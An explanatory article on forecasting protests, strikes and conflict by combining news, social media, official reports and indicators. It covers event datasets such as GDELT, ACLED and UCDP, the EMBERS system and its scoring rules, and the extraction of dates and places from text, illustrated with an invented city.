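# Combining news, social media, official reports and indicators to predict events

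## The sources and what each can show

Event forecasting estimates how likely it is that a protest, an outbreak, an armed clash or an economic crisis will happen in a given place and period. Governments, aid agencies and companies use forecasts to move people, medicine or money early enough to help. No single source covers such events well, so forecasters usually combine several, such as newspapers, social media, ministry bulletins and prices. These sources arrive at different speeds, cover different people and have different kinds of errors, and much of the work of building a forecasting system is dealing with those differences.

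*Event Prediction in the Big Data Era* (Zhao, 2020) represents an event as a time, a place and a meaning. One of its examples is a student protest in Hermosillo, Mexico, at 11 a.m. on 1 June 2019. An event record is a structured entry that states what happened, where, when and to whom. The paper distinguishes prediction from detection, which looks for events that have already happened or are under way.

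Forecasting estimates whether an event will happen, such as whether a city's buses will stop running in the coming week. Detection identifies an event that has already begun, for example from stranded passengers' complaints that the buses have stopped. Nowcasting estimates the present or the recent past before the reports on it are complete, such as how many strikes took place in the last fortnight when the bulletin listing them has yet to appear. The tasks overlap in practice. A forecast that relies on recent strikes first needs a nowcast of them. A system that detects a strike already in progress and labels the result a forecast will appear very accurate but give no advance warning.

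The usual guard against that is to measure lead time, the time between issuing a forecast and the first report of the event. Deng and Ning (2021), in *A Survey on Societal Event Forecasting with Deep Learning*, instead count the time steps up to the event itself. The two measures differ by the reporting delay, the time between an event and its first appearance in a given source. This delay may be minutes for a bus strike in a large city, but it can be months for a killing in a remote district.

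### Four kinds of source

News is the oldest source, and its content depends on what editors think their audience wants. *Measurement Sophistry* (Öberg, 2025) describes how local stories are picked up by national outlets and then by international agencies. Outlets close to an event cover smaller incidents in more detail, but they are also more likely to take sides. Deaths are far more likely than peaceful disputes to be reported beyond the local press, and the paper cites comparisons with observers on the ground that found serious under-reporting of non-lethal events. For an event such as a bus strike, local papers are therefore indispensable even when they are partisan, and the international agencies are of almost no use.

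News coverage also shifts over the years for reasons unrelated to events. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) mentions the early-2010s restructuring of BBC Monitoring, a service that translates local media, as one cause of uneven reporting. A fall in the number of articles about a province may mean that the province is calm or that a news bureau has closed.

Social media are faster, but it is harder to establish which people and places they cover. A platform's users don't represent the whole population, and the mix changes over time. By Zhao's figures, 21% of people in the United States used social media in September 2008 and 72% in May 2018, so a thousand angry posts did not mean the same thing in both years. In *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*, an account of a system for forecasting protests in Latin America, Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014) reported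 that about 5% of tweets carried coordinates and warned that these came from smartphone owners, who tended to be better off. For the rest, they had to rely on place names in the text of the tweets or in users' unverified profiles.

Official reports (bulletins, censuses, health returns) have roughly the opposite character. *Data Innovation in Demography, Migration and Human Mobility* (Bosco, Grubanov-Boskovic and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 articles and reports that used digital sources. It found that digital sources are available in near real time and give finer detail of place and time, while traditional statistics offer representative figures and transparent methods. Even in countries that run a permanent census, such as Italy, the results usually come out one to two years late. The review covers population and migration, and a labour ministry's fortnightly bulletin comes out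 much faster than a census, but the trade-off is similar. A ministry is also often a party to the events it reports on, so its silence about a strike at a state bus company is weak evidence that there isn't one.

Structured indicators are numbers published at regular intervals, such as exchange rates, fuel prices, unemployment rates or the volume of web searches for a term. They usually measure conditions under which an event becomes more or less likely, and seldom the event itself. An annual governance score may help identify which countries are prone to unrest, but it can't help predict the week in which unrest will occur.

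| Source | Speed | Coverage | Typical error | Geographical detail | Revision habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Minutes to days | Events that interest an audience; thin on small, peaceful ones | Many reports of one event; partisan slant in local outlets | Usually a town, though one article may name several | Outlets update stories, often without marking the change |
| Social media | Seconds to hours | Users of the platform, a shifting group | Rumour, copies, jokes, automated accounts | Exact for the few posts with coordinates, guesswork for the rest | Users delete posts and rarely correct them |
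| Official reports | Days to years | Whatever an office has the duty to count and can reach | Lateness; omissions where the office has an interest | Administrative areas | Formal corrections, sometimes long afterwards |
| Structured indicators | Daily for prices; monthly to yearly for economic statistics | Whatever markets trade or agencies survey | A loose link to the event itself | Often national only | Rare for market prices, routine for economic statistics |

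The four kinds of source overlap, although the table lists them in separate rows. Newspapers quote the ministry, social media posts link to newspaper articles, and much of the numerical data is derived from news reports.

### Datasets made from reports

To build an event dataset, a person or program reads reports and records each event as a row. Slides from Parus Analytics, the consultancy of the political scientist Philip Schrodt, illustrate this with a news sentence in which Iraqi leaders criticise Turkey for bombing Kurdish militants. The program looks up the actors and verbs in its dictionaries and produces two records. In the first, the Iraqi government criticises Turkey (code 111), and in the second, Turkey uses force against Kurdish rebels in Iraq (code 223).

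GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, does this at the largest scale. The GDELT Project's February 2015 announcement, *GDELT 2.0*, introduced updates every 15 minutes and machine translation from 65 languages. It also added a table that records every later mention of an event and when it was published, so users can see which outlets tend to be first. The GDELT Project's *Watching Our World Unfold* now gives the range as over 100 languages, with an archive back to 1979. In a sample row from the ONS, the United Kingdom's statistics office, the UK expresses an intent to cooperate with the EU, and the event has 120 articles, a tone of 2.4 and a Goldstein score of 3.0. The Goldstein score runs from −10 to 10 and rates how much a type of event tends to make a country less or more stable. It depends only on the type of event, so a protest by ten people scores the same as one by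 ten thousand. The article count covers only the 15-minute update in which the event first appeared, so it is a poor guide to how much coverage the event eventually received.

ICEWS, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, grew out of US government research and used similar software on a commercial news archive. Its regular public updates ran from 2015 to 2023, according to Schrodt (2023). The *POLECAT Documentation* describes its successor, a dataset produced by running a machine-learning coder on news in seven languages from over a thousand sources. It covers events from 2018 onward and is released weekly. A forecaster who trained a model on ICEWS can therefore no longer rely on regular ICEWS updates for new data.

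Machine-coded event counts can mislead forecasters because they can rise even when the true number of events stays roughly constant over a few years. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), a forecasting study that used ICEWS, attributes this to exponential growth in the number of stories the software reads, which brings more false positives and duplicates. A rise in the raw counts may therefore reflect more unrest or just more journalism. Dividing the counts by the total number of stories is a crude remedy, but better than nothing.

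ACLED, the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project, uses human researchers to read thousands of sources in over 75 languages, and it publishes weekly after several stages of review. *Lemonade* (2025), a paper on a multilingual event dataset, puts the staff at about 200 regional experts. ACLED covers political violence and demonstrations, including demonstrations of as few as three people. It corrects past entries as better information comes in and no longer issues formal versions, so a vintage, a copy of the data as it stood on a given date, is available only if someone saved it at the time. Entries also arrive late, and *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) examines how late.

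The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) is stricter about what counts as an event. Högbladh defines one as an organised actor's use of armed force that directly kills at least one person at a specific place and date. Coders, who are all full-time employees, begin with a monthly search of news archives for words such as "kill", "wounded" and "massacre", then check specialised sources to settle doubtful cases. Version 26.1 of the annual dataset covers 1989 to 2025. UCDP also releases a monthly "Candidate" dataset, with the warning that the annual one will leave out some of its events and add others. UCDP provides both through the same interface, each under a version number, which makes old versions much easier to recover than ACLED's.

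*CEHA* (2024), which presents a dataset of conflict in the Horn of Africa, lists 563 million events in GDELT and 350,000 in UCDP, and puts GDELT at over 400 times the size of ACLED. GDELT is larger partly because it includes statements and cooperation as well as violence, and partly because it contains duplicates, so it doesn't hold 400 times as much information as ACLED.

ACLED and UCDP disagree about many countries, and researchers on the two sides have argued over which is right. Öberg, who directs UCDP and is not neutral, says the two projects set out to measure different things, so neither is a standard for judging the other. He seems correct on that point. For example, UCDP would include the bus strike only if an armed group killed someone during it, and ACLED would include it only if a demonstration accompanied it. A team that used either dataset as its list of past transport strikes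 would train its model on something else and get no error message.

### From press clippings to EMBERS

Event coding dates from about 1965, when the World Event Interaction Survey (WEIS) began. Schrodt lists students and US naval cadets among those who coded the *New York Times* by hand under its scheme. A rival project, the Conflict and Peace Data Bank, worked in much the same way. In the late 1980s the Kansas Event Data Set automated the coding with software that looked up nouns and verb phrases in English-language reports. In the 2000s a new scheme called CAMEO merged the WEIS categories that coders had found ambiguous and added detail on violence and mediation. Its dictionary contained some 15,000 phrases. GDELT and ICEWS both adopted CAMEO.

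These projects mostly recorded past events. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme called Open Source Indicators to see whether public data could be used to warn of future events. "Open source" here means available to anyone without privileged access. The programme's best-documented system is EMBERS, which a partnership of universities and companies ran from November 2012. It covered civil unrest in ten Latin American countries. Its inputs included tweets, blogs, exchange rates and the number of people using the anonymity network Tor. By March 2014 it had issued over 12,000 warnings, around 40 a day, each with a date, a city, the group expected to protest, the reason and a probability.

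Unlike the many studies that "predicted" the Arab Spring afterwards, EMBERS was tested by IARPA on forecasts with a verifiable date, because the system emailed each one as soon as it was made. MITRE, an independent organisation, had analysts survey newspapers for protests and compile them into a monthly Gold Standard Report. This report was the ground truth, the set of event records against which forecasts are scored, and it left out any protest the newspapers hadn't reported.

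### A strike in an invented city

Marenga is an invented port city with a municipal bus company, a metro line and one large transport union. Every Sunday evening a small team states the probability that transport workers there will strike at some point from Monday to the following Sunday. In the notation of Deng and Ning, with steps of one day and the Sunday as time *t*, the lead time Δ is 1 and the window δ is 6, so the question covers *t* + 1 to *t* + 7. On one particular Sunday the team has this in front of it:

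- Local news: three papers have run 14 articles on transport pay, against a usual 4, and one reports that the union has voted to strike.
- Posts: 900 public posts name the bus company or the union, against a usual 300.
- Ministry bulletins: the labour ministry lists strike notices every two weeks. The latest list is nine days old and shows none for transport.
- Fuel prices: diesel in the region has risen 6% in four weeks.
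- Past strike counts: a list compiled by hand shows strikes in 26 of the last 260 weeks, with the most recent fortnight still provisional.

A probability measures how likely the strike is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The base rate is how often the event happens in comparable places and periods, here 26/260, or 0.10. A forecaster with no other information could predict a 10% chance every Sunday and be fairly accurate, so a system with five feeds has to be more accurate than that to justify its cost.

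Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, *p*/(1 − *p*). At the base rate they are 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9. New evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of how often it appears before strike weeks to how often it appears before quiet ones. Suppose the papers reported a strike vote in the week before 13 of the 26 strike weeks (a half) and before 26 of the 234 quiet weeks (a ninth). Such a report is then 4.5 times as common before a strike, so it raises the odds from 1/9 to 4.5/9, or 0.5, which is a probability of one third. A direct count gives the same result, since 13 of the 39 weeks that followed a reported vote had a strike. The clean ministry bulletin lowers this probability only slightly, because it came out before the vote.

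Suppose a tripling of posts is three times as common before strike weeks as before quiet ones. Multiplying the earlier odds of 0.5 by three gives 1.5, or a probability of 60%. But that step is valid only if the posts contain information that the article about the vote doesn't. If people are just sharing the article, the posts add nothing and the probability stays at one third. The right figure therefore depends on how the two sources are related, which can't be learned from either one alone.

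A system can account for the overlap between sources at two stages. Early fusion feeds all the sources into one model, which can learn from past weeks that posts and articles rise together. Late fusion makes a separate forecast from each source or group of sources (0.33 from the news, 0.25 from the posts, perhaps a little over 0.10 from fuel prices) and then combines the forecasts. EMBERS did both. It merged the output of five models, one of which was a single regression on tweets, news, exchange rates, Tor use and the event counts from ICEWS and GDELT.

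## Defining the event, the ground truth and the score

The Marenga team wants to predict whether transport workers will strike next week. Before it builds anything, it has to write down what counts as a strike, including whether to count a two-hour stoppage at one depot or a walkout that the union calls off on Monday morning. These rules determine which of the 260 past weeks the team labels as strike weeks, and it trains the model on those labels.

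### Type, place, time and threshold

For EMBERS, Ramakrishnan and colleagues defined civil unrest as protest by part of a population against the government or another large organisation over a specific grievance. The definition excludes gang members who stop buses to extort money from the owners, but includes residents who later protest that the government can't control the gangs. Software that searches for words has trouble with such distinctions. Saraf and Ramakrishnan report in *EMBERS AutoGSR* (2016) that GDELT recorded a protest because Pope Francis hoped to "demonstrate" the power of prayer, and that ICEWS recorded a march in Caracas that its leader had called off.

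A relief agency can do more with a forecast for one district and one week than with one for a province and a month, but event records become less reliable as the units of place and time shrink. Weidmann (2013), in *The higher the better?*, measured this with two lists of deadly clashes between insurgents and government or coalition troops in Afghanistan in 2008 and 2009. One list came from ACLED, which relied on media reports, and the other from a military log that WikiLeaks had released. For each place and period, he noted whether each list contained at least one clash. He then calculated the correlation between the lists, which is 1 if they always agree and about 0 if they are unrelated.

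| Unit | Number of units | With a clash in ACLED | With a clash in the military log | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Province and month | 816 | 58.7% | 61.6% | 0.68 |
| District and week | 41,392 | 4.1% | 5.9% | 0.29 |
| 20 km cell and three days | 546,507 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.15 |

Vague place names in news reports may explain part of the mismatch in the 20 km cells. Weidmann points out that they don't explain the mismatch in the districts well, because a news report usually names at least the district. Forecasts for small cells over a few days are too precise to check against such records.

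Many forecasts also need a size threshold, such as clashes with at least ten deaths. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) found that ACLED entered ten deaths whenever the real number was unknown, which produced artificial spikes at ten in countries such as Yemen. Those unknown cases all count as large clashes if the threshold is ten, but not if it is eleven. The paper also found that about 10% of the entries in UCDP's georeferenced dataset combine several events, although a field in the data marks them. It is worth plotting the recorded sizes before choosing a threshold and checking that a slightly different one gives similar results.

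These choices depend on who will use the forecast. Precision is the share of alerts that match a real event, and recall is the share of real events that some alert matched. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, found that some government analysts wanted high recall because they planned to sift a long list of alerts by their own methods. Others wanted high precision because they used the alerts as data on one region or to test a hypothesis, such as that disruptions in the oil market lead to unrest. The developers added an estimate of each alert's quality so that users could set their own cut-off. In Marenga, a hospital that has to get its night staff to work might accept several false alarms for every real strike, but a firm that pays for standby coaches for every alert probably wouldn't.

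### The Gold Standard Report

The programme behind EMBERS aimed to "beat the news", according to IARPA's *Open Source Indicators* page, so newspaper reports were the obvious standard for judging forecasts. Three research teams competed from April 2012, and MITRE's analysts compiled the ground truth by hand until March 2015, according to Reed's *Open Source Indicators Project*. Saraf and Ramakrishnan report that 15 to 18 political scientists and other specialists worked a combined 258 to 358 hours a week on it. Each entry in the resulting Gold Standard Report gave the place and date of a protest, its cause (wages or housing, for example), whether it was violent, which group took part and when a newspaper first reported it. Because MITRE was independent, the EMBERS team could not adjust the ground truth to suit its forecasts.

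But the evaluation was still circular, because news supplied both the ground truth and many of the inputs. Strictly speaking, such a system forecasts which protests newspapers will report. If newspapers ignore a rural province, EMBERS finds few articles about it and forecasts little unrest. MITRE's analysts, reading the same press, record no protests there, so the forecast looks correct whatever actually happened.

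AutoGSR, the software Saraf and Ramakrishnan built to reduce the manual work, extracts protests from news articles for analysts to confirm. The EMBERS team used the results both to score forecasts and to retrain the forecasting models, which made the evaluation more circular. AutoGSR's output for Brazil shows how much the event count can depend on one outlet. In November 2015 the software found every Brazilian protest in MITRE's report, but only 27% of the protests it listed were in that report, which implies that it listed nearly four times as many "events" as MITRE. It had been collecting stories from a live news portal as well as the printed newspaper's website, and it treated successive versions of a developing story as separate protests. The developers removed the extra pages in January 2016.

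Replacing MITRE's list with an existing dataset would also have changed the results. Saraf and Ramakrishnan compared daily counts for the ten countries over the last three months of 2015. The correlation with MITRE's counts ranged from −0.12 to 0.50 for ICEWS and from −0.08 to 0.35 for GDELT. Saraf and Ramakrishnan were promoting a rival product, whose correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.86, though in Mexico GDELT correlated better with MITRE's counts than their product did. Even so, the correlations for ICEWS and GDELT are low enough that a model trained on one of these datasets could look useless when scored against another.

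The best remedy is to check the ground truth against a source outside the news. In Marenga, the team could compare the newspaper-based list with the bus company's departure log, which records whether the buses ran, for a sample of, say, 50 weeks. Without such a log, the team could use some newspapers only for the ground truth, but this would be only a partial fix because newspapers copy each other.

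### Biases in event records

The effect of source choice is clearest where researchers have several records of the same violence. In *Views to a Kill*, Davenport and Ball (2002) compared newspapers, human rights documents and eyewitness interviews on state terror in Guatemala, and found that each recorded different aspects of it. As *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* summarises, newspapers under-reported rural violence, which was expensive to reach and interested their readers less. Human rights organisations emphasised killings with many victims, while the interviews gave a mainly rural picture. A model trained only on the newspapers would have placed too much of the terror in the cities.

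Bias of this kind can also make an input look more informative about violence than it is. The same paper recounts a dispute over mobile phones in Africa, where places with coverage had more recorded violence. Pierskalla and Hollenbach argued in 2013 that phones help armed groups to coordinate. Weidmann objected that phones also help witnesses to reach journalists. In reply, Hollenbach and Pierskalla showed that the pattern held for events with many deaths, which tend to reach the news anyway. It also held when they added simulated events to areas without coverage, assuming that up to 25% of events there were missing. Their reply is fairly convincing on the causes of violence, but phone coverage can still improve forecasts of recorded violence without improving forecasts of actual violence, which are what an aid agency needs.

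Records of real events can also have the wrong details. Weidmann (2015), in *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data*, linked news-based records from Afghanistan to military reports of the same incidents and found more errors where there were fewer observers. According to his summary for Good Authority, a political science website, only about half of the news-based locations in 1,077 matched pairs were within 15 km of the position in the military database. Location errors grew with distance from densely populated areas and were smaller for roadside bombs than for gunfights, probably because more people see the aftermath of a bomb. The two sources gave the same number of casualties in about half of the cases, and the media showed no general tendency to exaggerate or understate them. The comparison covers only events that reached the international press.

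Some recorded events never happened. Fritz, Mehrl and colleagues (2023), in *All that glitters is not gold*, attribute such records to propaganda, rumour and reports that name the wrong side in a battle, and cite studies in which over 60% of machine-coded conflict records were false. They built a model that treats the recorded events as a mixture of real ones and random false ones. In a simulation where about 5% of events were false and the true strength of one factor was 2.0, an ordinary model estimated it at 1.56 on average, and theirs at 1.98. On 4,362 clashes from the Syrian civil war, however, the two models gave similar results. *Assessing Reporting Delays* overstates the Syrian analysis by citing it as a demonstration of bias. The correction also assumes that false events occur at random, which is presumably untrue of propaganda.

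Other events appear in no source at all. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) separates these from recorded events with uncertain death tolls, and estimates only the second kind of uncertainty. A team can put a range around a reported toll, but its records alone won't tell it how many clashes nobody reported. (Late entries are easier to deal with, since they do eventually appear.)

### Four dates and a quality score

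Scoring an alert against an event record involves four dates. For one real EMBERS alert, about a protest in the Brazilian state of Paraná, they were:

- Issued: 3 March 2013, when EMBERS sent the alert.
- Predicted: 10 March, the day on which the alert placed the protest.
- Actual: 8 March, when the protest took place.
- Reported: 9 March, when a newspaper first covered it.

The lead time, from issuing the prediction to the first report of the event, was six days. The two-day gap between the predicted and actual dates is separate from the lead time and counts towards quality.

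EMBERS accepted any alert issued before the reported date, even if the protest had already taken place. An alert sent on 8 March, after the crowd had gone home, would still have had a lead time of one day. Longer reporting delays leave more time for such late alerts to count. A system can also get two weeks of lead time just by finding the organisers' announcement. Where protest is lawful, over 75% of protests are planned or announced beforehand, according to Muthiah, Arredondo and colleagues in *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators*. Finding an announcement is useful to someone who hasn't read it, but it is a different skill from anticipating a spontaneous protest.

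Ramakrishnan and colleagues scored each pair of alert and event from 0 to 4, with up to one point each for date, location, event type and population:

Quality score = date score + location score + event type score + population score

Date score = 1 − min(|actual date − predicted date|, 7) / 7

Location score = (*l*₁ + *l*₁*l*₂ + *l*₁*l*₂*l*₃) / 3

Here *l*₁, *l*₂ and *l*₃ are 1 if the country, state and city are right and 0 otherwise. Because they are multiplied, the right city name in the wrong state adds nothing to the score. The event type score works the same way, with unrest, its cause and whether it was violent as the three levels. The population score is 1 if the alert named the right group and 0 otherwise.

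Suppose an alert forecasts that transport workers will protest peacefully over wages in Marenga on 10 June. The protest takes place on 12 June in another city in the same state, and it turns violent.

| Part | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Wrong by 2 days | 1 − 2/7 = 0.714 |
| Location | State right, city wrong | 2/3 = 0.667 |
| Event type | Cause right, violence wrong | 2/3 = 0.667 |
| Population | Group right | 1 |
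| Total | | 3.05 |

An alert that would have sent the police to the wrong city, unprepared for violence, thus gets 3.05 out of 4. Any alert that EMBERS' rules allow to be compared with an event gets at least 0.67, because it already has the right country and forecasts some kind of unrest.

Scores also depend on which version of the formulas a team uses. Muthiah and colleagues gave the Paraná alert 3.09. The alert named Curitiba, 84.5 km from the actual protest in Matinhos, and gave the cause as wages instead of housing. They scored the location by distance, as 1 − 84.5/300 = 0.72, and gave credit for forecasting a peaceful protest despite the wrong cause. Under the formulas above, the same alert scores 0.667 for location and only 0.333 for event type, for a total of 2.71. A difference of 0.38 between two systems may therefore come entirely from the scoring.

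### Matching alerts to events

A month can contain many alerts and many events, so scoring requires a rule for matching them. In EMBERS, an alert could be paired with an event only if it came before the first report of the event, the country matched, and the predicted date was within seven days of the actual date. A stricter version also required the predicted and actual locations to be within 300 km of each other. An algorithm for maximum weighted bipartite matching then chose the set of allowed pairs with the highest total quality, using each alert and each event at most once.

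Suppose two alerts forecast peaceful wage protests in Marenga, by teachers on 3 March and by transport workers on 6 March. Transport workers protest on 4 March and teachers on 7 March, with the city, the cause and the absence of violence all as forecast. Pairing alerts and events by date gives an average quality of 2.86, because the group is wrong in both pairs. Pairing them by group gives 3.57, so the algorithm chooses that pairing. Critics object that such "crossing" matches ignore the order of events. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tried a version that forbids them, which produced fewer matches and lower quality. The crossing match seems fairer in this example, since the first alert was for a teachers' protest, but among hundreds of similar protests the algorithm will find many high-scoring pairs by chance.

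Under the seven-day rule, an alert can easily match an event by chance. Suppose protests occur at random across a country, ten a month on average, and someone issues an alert with an invented date. Allowing seven days either side of that date gives a 15-day window, which contains five protests on average. The chance that it contains none is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, so the alert has a 99% chance of a possible match. If the 300 km rule also applies and a fifth of the protests fall within that radius, the average drops to one and the chance to 63%. If only protests in Marenga count, and they make up a twentieth of the total, the chance is 22%. A system with no skill can therefore achieve excellent precision by issuing a modest number of such alerts, although one that issues many will eventually run out of events to match.

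EMBERS' results are consistent with this. Its lead in quality over a simple model based on recent protest rates was about 0.4 points under the country-wide rule and about 1.0 under the 300 km rule. The more lenient country-wide rule apparently helped the simple model more than it helped EMBERS. Average quality also covers only matched pairs, so false alarms don't reduce it, and it means little without precision and recall. If a system issues 40 alerts in a month with 30 events, and 24 of the alerts match events, its precision is 24/40, or 0.60, and its recall is 24/30, or 0.80.

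### The Brier score

None of this uses the probability attached to each forecast. The Brier score does. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = mean of (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Suppose Marenga has one strike in ten weeks. The team gave a strike a probability of 0.60 before the week it happened, 0.60 before one quiet week and 0.05 before each of the other eight. The squared errors are 0.16 for the strike, 0.36 for the false alarm and 0.0025 for each of the other weeks. They add up to 0.54, so the average over ten weeks is 0.054. A forecaster who gave the base rate of 0.10 every week would have scored (0.81 + 9 × 0.01)/10, or 0.09. The team did better despite its false alarm, but ten weeks are far too few to establish that it has any skill.

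The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true probability is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*.

Brier scores are comparable only between forecasts of the same cases, because rare events make low scores easy to get. A forecaster who gave a probability of zero every week in Marenga would get a Brier score of 0.10, almost as good as forecasting the base rate every week. In Weidmann's three-day cells, where ACLED recorded clashes in 0.4% of cases, a forecaster who always gave zero would score 0.004 and miss every clash.

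EMBERS reported a "probability score" of 1 − (*o* − *p*)², for which higher is better. Its *o* was 1 if the alert matched any event in the Gold Standard Report, so the score depended on how generous the matching rule was. The score also covered only the alerts that EMBERS issued, so a protest with no alert didn't affect it. The Marenga team, by contrast, has to give a probability every Sunday and is penalized for every strike it fails to foresee.

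### Misuse of protest forecasts

A government could use an alert that names a city, a date and a group to prevent a protest as easily as to manage traffic around it. Muthiah and colleagues acknowledge that both democratic and non-democratic governments could abuse a system like EMBERS. They argue that transparent and accountable democratic institutions are the proper safeguard, and that outlawing the science would be wrong. They also argue that forecasts can do good, because a government can learn from protests what people care about enough to make sacrifices for, and if it learns of a grievance early, it can address it before anyone has to march. They suggest that even a dictatorship might benefit its citizens by using such a system. The theories they cite attribute the collapse of dictatorships to a lack of credible information about what people think, so they suggest that better information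 could encourage a negotiated transition to democracy instead.

The argument about democracies is reasonable, within limits. The one about dictatorships is much weaker, since it includes no case in which a forecast led to a concession, and a regime that learns who will protest and where can arrest the organisers. Accountable institutions are also no safeguard in countries that lack them. A developer can limit harm more directly, for example by restricting who receives the alerts or leaving out the group and the exact place when the user doesn't need them. The Marenga hospital needs to know whether the buses will run, but it doesn't need the names of the union's leaders.

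Government responses also complicate the scoring. If an alert leads ministers to settle a dispute or police to prevent a march, no protest enters the ground truth and the alert counts as a false alarm. A team whose forecasts influence events should therefore record what users did with each alert, or it may train its model to stop issuing warnings that help prevent protests.

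## Aligning reports in time, place and subject

The Marenga team now has a rule for what counts as a strike but can't yet apply it to its sources. On Thursday 4 June, a reporter writes that bus drivers will stop work "next Saturday". On the day of the stoppage, a passenger at the central terminal posts "no buses AGAIN". Two weeks later, the ministry publishes a row with a company's register number, a code for a stoppage and a head count. To compare the three reports, the team has to turn each into an event record with the same fields.

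EMBERS processed about 4.6 million messages a day, according to Doyle, Katz and colleagues in *The EMBERS Architecture for Streaming Predictive Analytics*. Its software identified the language of each text, reduced words to their dictionary forms, marked the names of people, places and organisations, and then worked out the dates and the place. It had to identify the language first because the later rules depend on it. For example, Spanish "mañana" can mean "tomorrow" or "morning", while Portuguese has a separate word for each ("amanhã" and "manhã").

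### Dates

Most writers give dates relative to the day of writing, so the software needs to know that day to work out the date they mean. In their paper on planned protests, Muthiah and colleagues give the example of a tweet from 10 June 2014 containing the words "We'll get together on Friday". Because the verb is in the future tense, "Friday" is resolved to 13 June 2014. EMBERS resolved just over 80% of date expressions correctly.

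"Next Saturday" is harder, because on a Thursday some people mean the Saturday two days away and others mean the one after. *ContextFact* (2026), a paper on memory in conversational AI systems, takes "next" to mean the nearest future occurrence, which gives 6 June for the Marenga article. Any fixed rule will be wrong for some writers, but the team can choose between rules by comparing old strike announcements with the days drivers stopped work. The team should also count from the date of the earliest copy. If a weekly paper reprints the Thursday article on Saturday 6 June, counting from the reprint gives 13 June instead. Expressions such as "next week" should stay as a range of days, since the writer didn't specify one.

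Language models are good at spotting such expressions but less reliable at the arithmetic. In *ContextFact*, GPT-4.1-mini converted "next month" in a conversation from 14 August 2023 to August instead of September. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, placed "last week" nearly a year too early. *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (2025) tested six leading models of the time on finding time expressions and translating them into a formal notation, and their average score was 0.62 out of 1. Newer models probably do better, but a calendar library gets the sums right every time, so there is little reason to use a model for them. *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (2026) recommends having the model find a phrase such as "within five weeks" and ordinary code calculate the date. If the date is wrong, a developer can then see whether the error is in the phrase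 or the rule without running the model again.

### Two silent failures

In early 2015 the EMBERS developers replaced their date software, TIMEN, with HeidelTime, which supported more languages and was under active development. HeidelTime had no rules for Portuguese, so they translated the Spanish ones. That March about a million Brazilians demonstrated to demand the removal of President Dilma Rousseff. EMBERS picked up the beginning of the protests but missed the sudden rise in their number.

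In their review of EMBERS' first four years, Muthiah and colleagues trace the miss to the translated rules. The planned-protest model needed a future date in the same sentence as a phrase such as "plan to strike", so it issued fewer alerts when the software recognised fewer dates. This model had produced about 68% of the alerts during Brazil's protests of June 2013. The developers don't list the rules that failed, but weekday names show how a translation could go wrong. Friday is "viernes" in Spanish and "sexta-feira" in Portuguese, and Brazilians usually shorten it to "sexta", which also means "sixth".

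The old software had handled Portuguese, so comparing the two packages would have exposed the problem. According to Doyle and colleagues, EMBERS archived its data at key points so that developers could replay past periods. The developers could have run both packages on the messages from June 2013 and counted the dates that each one found.

The failure in Mexico was smaller in scope. Protests over 43 missing students had been going on since October 2014, and the organisers chose 1 December for the next large one because President Enrique Peña Nieto had taken office on that day in 2012. On Twitter people wrote the date as #1Dmx, for "1 diciembre, México", which EMBERS didn't recognise. The system forecast a nationwide event for that day but missed the individual cities and the scale. The developers think the hashtag may have been one of the main reasons. That is plausible, though they report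 no rerun with the hashtag added. A general rule for such tags would also have needed care, since "1D" was the usual abbreviation for the band One Direction in 2014.

The software produced no error message in either case, because it drops any text without a recognised date. The team in Marenga could detect such failures by tracking the share of texts in each language that yield at least one date. If that share is normally 30% and falls to 12% after a software update, someone should check the date rules. A weekly list of common hashtags that contain digits but match no date rule would help with cases like #1Dmx.

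### Places

Because so few tweets carried coordinates, EMBERS needed fallbacks. According to Ramakrishnan and colleagues, it looked first for coordinates, then at the place field that Twitter let users attach to a tweet, and finally at the user's profile and the place names in the tweet itself. These sources can point to different places. If someone from Marenga who now lives in Madrid posts about the strike, the coordinates show Madrid, the profile may still show Marenga and the text names the bus terminal. Coordinates are the most precise, but they show where the writer was, and a forecaster needs the place the writer was describing.

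News articles have no coordinates and usually name several places, including the reporter's location and the newspaper's home town. To choose between them, EMBERS used probabilistic soft logic, a method in which statements can be partly true, with values from 0 to 1. One rule was that if a text contains a place name, and the name refers to a certain place, then the article is about that place. Muthiah and colleagues work through an example with the name "Washington". The software is certain that this is a place name (1.0) and gives a value of 0.6 to the claim that it refers to Washington, D.C. The method combines the two conditions as follows:

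Truth of both conditions = max(0, 1.0 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.6

Shortfall of the rule = max(0, truth of conditions − truth of conclusion)

The shortfall is 0.5 if the software gives a value of 0.1 to the conclusion that the article is about Washington, D.C., and zero if it gives 0.7. Another copy of the rule supports Washington State with a value of 0.2, and other names in the article add further rules. The software then looks for the values that give the smallest total penalty. It calculates this total by multiplying each rule's shortfall (or its square) by the rule's weight and adding the results.

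Place names received full weight, while names of people and organisations that contain a place, such as "mayor of Buenos Aires", received half because they are less informative. The software also required the chosen city to lie in the chosen state and country. When a name was ambiguous, it favoured the larger place, so it assigned "Los Angeles" on its own to the city in California rather than Los Ángeles in Chile. This is sensible for international news but wrong for a Chilean local paper. *Geolocating News about Extreme Climate Events* (2026) uses a simpler rule, which gives an ambiguous name the coordinates closest to the unambiguous places in the same article. This avoids the bias towards larger places when the article gives enough context.

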